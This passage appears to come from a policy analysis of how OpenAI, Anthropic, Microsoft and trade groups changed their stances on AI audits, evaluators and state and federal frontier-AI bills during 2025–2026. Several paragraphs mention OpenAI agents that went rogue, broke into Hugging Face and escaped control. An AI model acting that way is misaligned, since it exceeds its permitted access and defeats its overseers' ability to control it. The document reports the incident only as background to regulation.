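| 13 May | Endorses SB 315, including audits | British testers find a new version of Anthropic's Mythos much better at hacking |
| 2 June | Proposes federal audits and assessments | Trump signs his order on voluntary testing |
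| 15 July | Calls audits a core element of state laws | Hugging Face discloses the break-in the next day |
| 21 August | Asks California to cover models in training | OpenAI's Astra has reached a critical cyber threshold |
| 9 September | Endorses SB 813 and AB 1405 | Newsom signs both |
| 15 September | Backs assessments in the FRONTIER Act | The bill is waiting in committee |

OpenAI endorsed audits two months before the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in, so the incident cannot explain the endorsement. OpenAI had detected some irregular activity by its agents in May, so private worries might have played a part, but no public evidence connects those worries to SB 315. The incident probably explains the August request, in which OpenAI extended its proposals from released models to models in training soon after losing control of some. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national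 AI safety rules* (2026) also links OpenAI's September campaign to the rogue agents.

Lehane cited the "recent jump in capabilities" as OpenAI's reason for supporting some of September's California bills that it had not endorsed before. The timing is plausible, because OpenAI had announced Astra's hacking ability in August. The explanation works less well for Illinois. Models were improving quickly that spring, but the politics changed more than the technology in the about five weeks OpenAI took to go from backing a liability shield to backing audits. More capable models are also a better argument for testing safeguards than for checking whether a company followed its own framework.

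Since 2024, OpenAI's statements have most consistently called for one national standard. That explains why the company would support a state bill that resembled the laws in California and New York, but not why it would accept the audit clause, which made Illinois's law less like the other two. Lehane's remarks to Bordelon suggest a reason. He said the question in these Democratic states was not whether they would regulate but "what kind" of regulation they would choose. A company that expects a law anyway can gain influence by supporting a version it can accept.

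The Illinois bill also placed a fairly small burden on developers. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* describes liability for catastrophic harm as SB 1047's most controversial provision. SB 315 has low fines and, like the laws in California and New York, largely avoids new liability. A developer can accept a critical audit report much more easily than a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster. However, SB 53 also created little liability, and OpenAI still sought an exemption from it in 2025, so something else must have changed by May 2026.

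Public opinion is the most likely additional reason for the change. Lehane told Bordelon that government involvement gives the public confidence in AI, and Bordelon describes the campaign as partly a response to growing opposition. Transformer suggests that Lehane may have been "reading the room" after the anger over SB 3444. Reuters reported that by September OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company another reason to look well governed. This evidence is all circumstantial, and an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the change in Illinois to the "iterative process" of getting legislation right.

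### Would audits protect OpenAI from competitors?

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August proposals could create a regulatory "moat" that protects established companies from new competitors. OpenAI (2025) had made a similar point a year earlier in a post about its letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." According to The Next Web, OpenAI and other large developers already do most of what OpenAI wants Congress to require.

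Lehane replies that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, not to startups and researchers far from the frontier. He also argues that public standards would reduce the power of the leading companies, which now largely write their own rules. Khan, who is not fully persuaded, compares audits and pre-release tests to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches when it enters the frontier. She says the effect depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

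At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, audits alone would be a small expense for a company large enough to need one. Monitoring every training run could be a bigger burden. OpenAI told California that its new safeguards had required substantial engineering, used "meaningful compute" and delayed research. The computing cost should grow roughly with the size of a company's training runs, but the cost of engineers and software may not. If every developer needed a monitoring team costing $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $20 billion.

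The moat argument therefore applies better to the August request than to the endorsement of SB 315. It also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI asked California for an exemption instead of tougher rules in 2025, when it was already larger than most competitors. Kimura thinks the proposals could both protect OpenAI from competition and be necessary for safety. Lawmakers can reduce that protection without losing the safety benefits by phasing in the expensive duties. The FRONTIER Act does this by reserving adequacy assessments for very large developers.

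## Anthropic, other companies, trade groups and commentators

In June 2026, four weeks after OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit bill, Anthropic called for laws that would require leading developers to undergo outside evaluation and let governments block dangerous models. A year earlier, Anthropic had asked only for disclosure. Microsoft has since moved toward a similar position, while most trade groups still oppose mandatory audits.

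### Anthropic's case for disclosure

*The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, which Anthropic published on 7 July 2025, proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, certify their own compliance with it and release a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, but nobody outside the company would check it. This was less than Anthropic had suggested in 2024, when it recommended third-party auditors to Governor Newsom.

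Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also acknowledged that people disagreed about whether and when models could cause a catastrophe. It said published frameworks would give policymakers evidence for deciding whether to regulate further, and a legal duty to publish would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they were then making voluntarily.

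SB 53 followed much the same plan, and Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September. The company still preferred federal rules but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had worried that SB 1047's "precise tests" would be too rigid and soon out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He overstated the problem, since the bill's final text let developers choose their own tests. He thought SB 53 struck a good balance but could go further.

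Anthropic also endorsed the Illinois bill, SB 315, before it passed in May 2026, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Anthropic thereby accepted an outside check on compliance, whereas in 2025 it had proposed that companies certify themselves. But it had also helped shape the amendments that delayed the audits and set qualifications for auditors.

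### Evaluators and a power to block

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time to go beyond transparency. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which regulators test before they carry passengers, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require each covered developer to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review saying whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. The company could protect confidential information but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing criticism. METR and Redwood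 had less freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, because they had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards.

This is an adequacy assessment, which the Illinois law does not require. Illinois auditors check compliance, whereas Anthropic would have developers certify their own compliance each year, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator could report that a company's bioweapons test was too easy, but no outsider would routinely confirm that staff had run it before release. The FRONTIER Act would require checks of both adequacy and compliance for the largest companies.

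Anthropic was more cautious about incident reports. It kept California's 15-day deadline and copied the state's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so a loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury. Under that definition, the escape of OpenAI's agents would have led to the same argument as in California.

The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws, so the framework would probably cover many Claude models that those laws miss. This counts against the accusation, predicted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.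 The size test also exempts most startups. Alder, the invented company with $300 million in revenue, would have no duties unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Many AI safety advocates, including Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, objected that the draft was weaker than both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own framework.

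| | July 2025 proposal | June 2026 framework | October 2026 draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | None | Evaluators review the company's risk assessments | Evaluators assess models and practices |
| Who may evaluate | Not applicable | Government standards for evaluators, and possibly licences | Evaluators certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Not proposed | Several options, including orders from an agency or a court | Commerce must persuade a federal court that the risk is imminent |
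| State laws | Proposal suited to states or Congress | Congress should displace them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Displaced on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without standards or licences, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic had called this problem "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that governments rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

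The rules on blocking a model drew even more criticism. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not, as Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out, the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to restrict than under existing law.

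The draft's wording on state laws was a retreat from Anthropic's June framework. Anthropic had said that Congress should displace state laws only with a regime that met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework, and the draft omitted several of those measures. The draft's use of courts was consistent with the framework, which included court enforcement as an option.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas in legislative form, and that the text did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough"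 and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

Cimino also noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. That reluctance is a reason to offer some preemption, but it doesn't explain why the draft had weaker rules for evaluators than a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

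Mowshowitz rejected Cimino's comparison with workplace safety, where courts can act quickly against urgent dangers. He argued that those dangers are ordinary ones that officials can weigh against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders come close to this. Hashim, though highly critical, thought Anthropic's draft improved on that bill in its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

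### Where Anthropic stands now

On 30 November, Amodei again asked Congress to regulate frontier developers. In his letter, he outlined five branches of AI safety regulation and described how Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of them, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

A week later he said the October draft went beyond what he had intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that he had not read the draft and that its preemption language was too broad, but that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. He plans to lobby personally for state and federal AI policy. His explanation is plausible for the preemption wording, which Anthropic had quickly promised to fix, but less satisfying for the rest of the bill, which the company had been showing to congressional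 offices.

Anthropic's position and the bills have both changed. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, most of the change was in the legislation. California replaced SB 1047, which Anthropic had supported with reservations, with SB 53, which closely matched Anthropic's own proposal. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic went from warning against rigid government standards to asking for mandatory evaluators and a power to block models. On the Illinois bill, both sides shifted, as Anthropic accepted audits and legislators amended the audit requirements partly at its request.

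Anthropic says its position changed because AI progress had accelerated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it wrote that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei had preferred transparency rules while the risks were too unclear for precise regulation. In 2025, the company had likewise presented disclosure as a way to find out whether stronger rules were necessary.

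### Microsoft, Google, Meta and xAI

**Microsoft** made its clearest call for binding rules in December 2026. Its paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* asks governments to evaluate advanced models and set legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, Newsweek reports. It also recommends protection against misuse, better responses to incidents and cooperation between countries. Government evaluation avoids the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their assessors, but it requires a much larger public agency.

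Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that industry standards were a good first step but "aren't enough on their own". He gave a reason similar to Anthropic's, that AI is developing faster than the systems that govern it.

**Google** and OpenAI have disagreed with Anthropic over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic presumably supported the proposal, since its June framework called for regular evaluation. OpenAI had supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, so the disagreement may have been about the type or frequency of the checks.

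The main objection to that timetable is time. The most limited audit can take a few months, so a company might finish one assessment just as the next began and have evaluators there almost all year. Cost is a weak objection, because at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, three of these audits a year would cost between $900,000 and $1.8 million, less than 0.4% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

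**Meta** refused to sign the European code but mildly supported SB 53, while warning that a patchwork of state laws could hamper innovation, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. This account needs some caution because the paper also gives SB 53's maximum fine as $10 million instead of $1 million. Supporting a disclosure law like SB 53 would not commit Meta to audits in any case.

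**xAI** accepted the European code's rule on outside evaluators when it signed the safety chapter, and Elon Musk had supported SB 1047, which would have required audits. Its record therefore shows less change than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Those who held out

In September 2025 two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against SB 53, California's AI disclosure bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. In 2026 the Chamber of Progress joined NetChoice and CCIA in opposing Illinois's audit requirement as premature, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports.

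By then the dispute had narrowed to the audit clause, the only part of the bill some opponents would have removed. Disclosure was already law in California and New York, so opponents may have accepted it only because they had lost that argument.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought state AI laws could be unconstitutional, according to the United States Studies Centre. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden it excessively. A court might agree with the firm if states imposed rules so different that no company could follow them all. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were elsewhere. The three states' frontier AI laws are also similar enough for a company to comply with all of them.

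### Commentators and legislators who moved

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has endorsed SB 27, the bill that would let California slow AI research, although he says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago. He now fears delay more than clumsy implementation. He also argues that calling for a federal bill instead is no longer credible.

On other questions, Mowshowitz changed what he asks for more than what he believes. He writes that the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage were always a compromise, and that complaints about them were just as valid in earlier years. Supporters of regulation accepted them because opponents could describe frightening scenarios about what lower thresholds might cover. The Hugging Face break-in gave supporters a real example to point to, so he thinks they can now ask for more.

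Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan changed their federal proposal in seven weeks. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Trahan's office, they credit stakeholder feedback for the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption and sharper rules on audits and incident reports. Bullock, who had criticised OpenAI's liability shield bill in Illinois, called the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he expected it to be hard to pass.

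Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment supported the bill because he thought federal third-party evaluation would quickly build expertise that the executive branch lacked and give the government insight into how companies use their own models. He found this especially persuasive "after the past few weeks", in which OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked the bill because it was restrained, covering only a handful of companies and relying on independent verifiers who can adapt faster than fixed rules.

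AVERI also praised the bill but wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Nat Purser, its policy director, later criticised Anthropic's draft because it would displace many state safety laws without letting federal rules evolve. Under that draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen them.

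These critics support audits but doubt that audits can achieve much if a company writes its own rules or picks a lenient assessor. The NYU centre takes the same view and wants states to set standards for companies' frameworks.

### What caused the changes

**Faster capability growth** is the best-documented cause. Anthropic, Microsoft's Suleyman and Mowshowitz all give it as a reason for wanting stronger rules, and Anthropic named the model that led it to this view. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Anthropic published its framework after Mythos had found the vulnerabilities. However, these motives are self-reported, and companies have an incentive to describe their products as powerful.

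OpenAI and Anthropic both supported mandatory outside checks by June. Hugging Face disclosed the rogue agents' break-in on 16 July, so it cannot be the reason for their initial support. The break-in did influence later decisions. Leicht cited the events of July, and Caleb Knapp, a policy manager at the group Secure AI Now, named the OpenAI incident as a reason to act quickly on the FRONTIER Act. But the bill's sponsors had already included independent reviews in their June draft.

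**State laws** gave companies a reason to negotiate over federal ones. According to Cimino's statement, Anthropic sees common federal standards for disclosure and incident reporting as part of a trade for limits on state rules. OpenAI has been equally open about planning to turn similar state laws into a national standard. State laws better explain why both companies wanted a federal bill than why they wanted it to include outside evaluation, since only Illinois required audits, and both companies supported that requirement.

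**Staff warnings and resignations** in autumn 2026 came too late to explain the changes in May and June. Hashim lists employees' warnings of disaster, along with the summer's incidents, among the events that made AI safety more politically important. The warnings and resignations may have added to the pressure on Anthropic to revise its draft or on Amodei to write again in November. But Cimino attributed the revision to flaws that critics had found in the text, and no company has publicly said that resignations led it to change its audit policy.

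The evidence on **public opinion** is also mostly circumstantial. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Newsweek that public trust in AI had fallen, "perhaps to an all-time low", and that there was more agreement than ever on the need to pace frontier development. Legislators who need votes have a reason to respond. For companies, the closest thing to direct evidence is Chris Lehane's remark that government involvement gives the public confidence in AI, but he did not say this was why OpenAI endorsed audits.

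Anthropic in particular also faced pressure in the other direction. The US government had put export controls on its Mythos and Fable models, then lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a video published with Zimmermann's article. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the October draft to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's export controls, but his concern about abuse of the power to halt a model is consistent with Hashim's reading. That reading would explain why Anthropic wrote a bill that made the power so difficult to use, after asking in June for the government to be able to block dangerous models.
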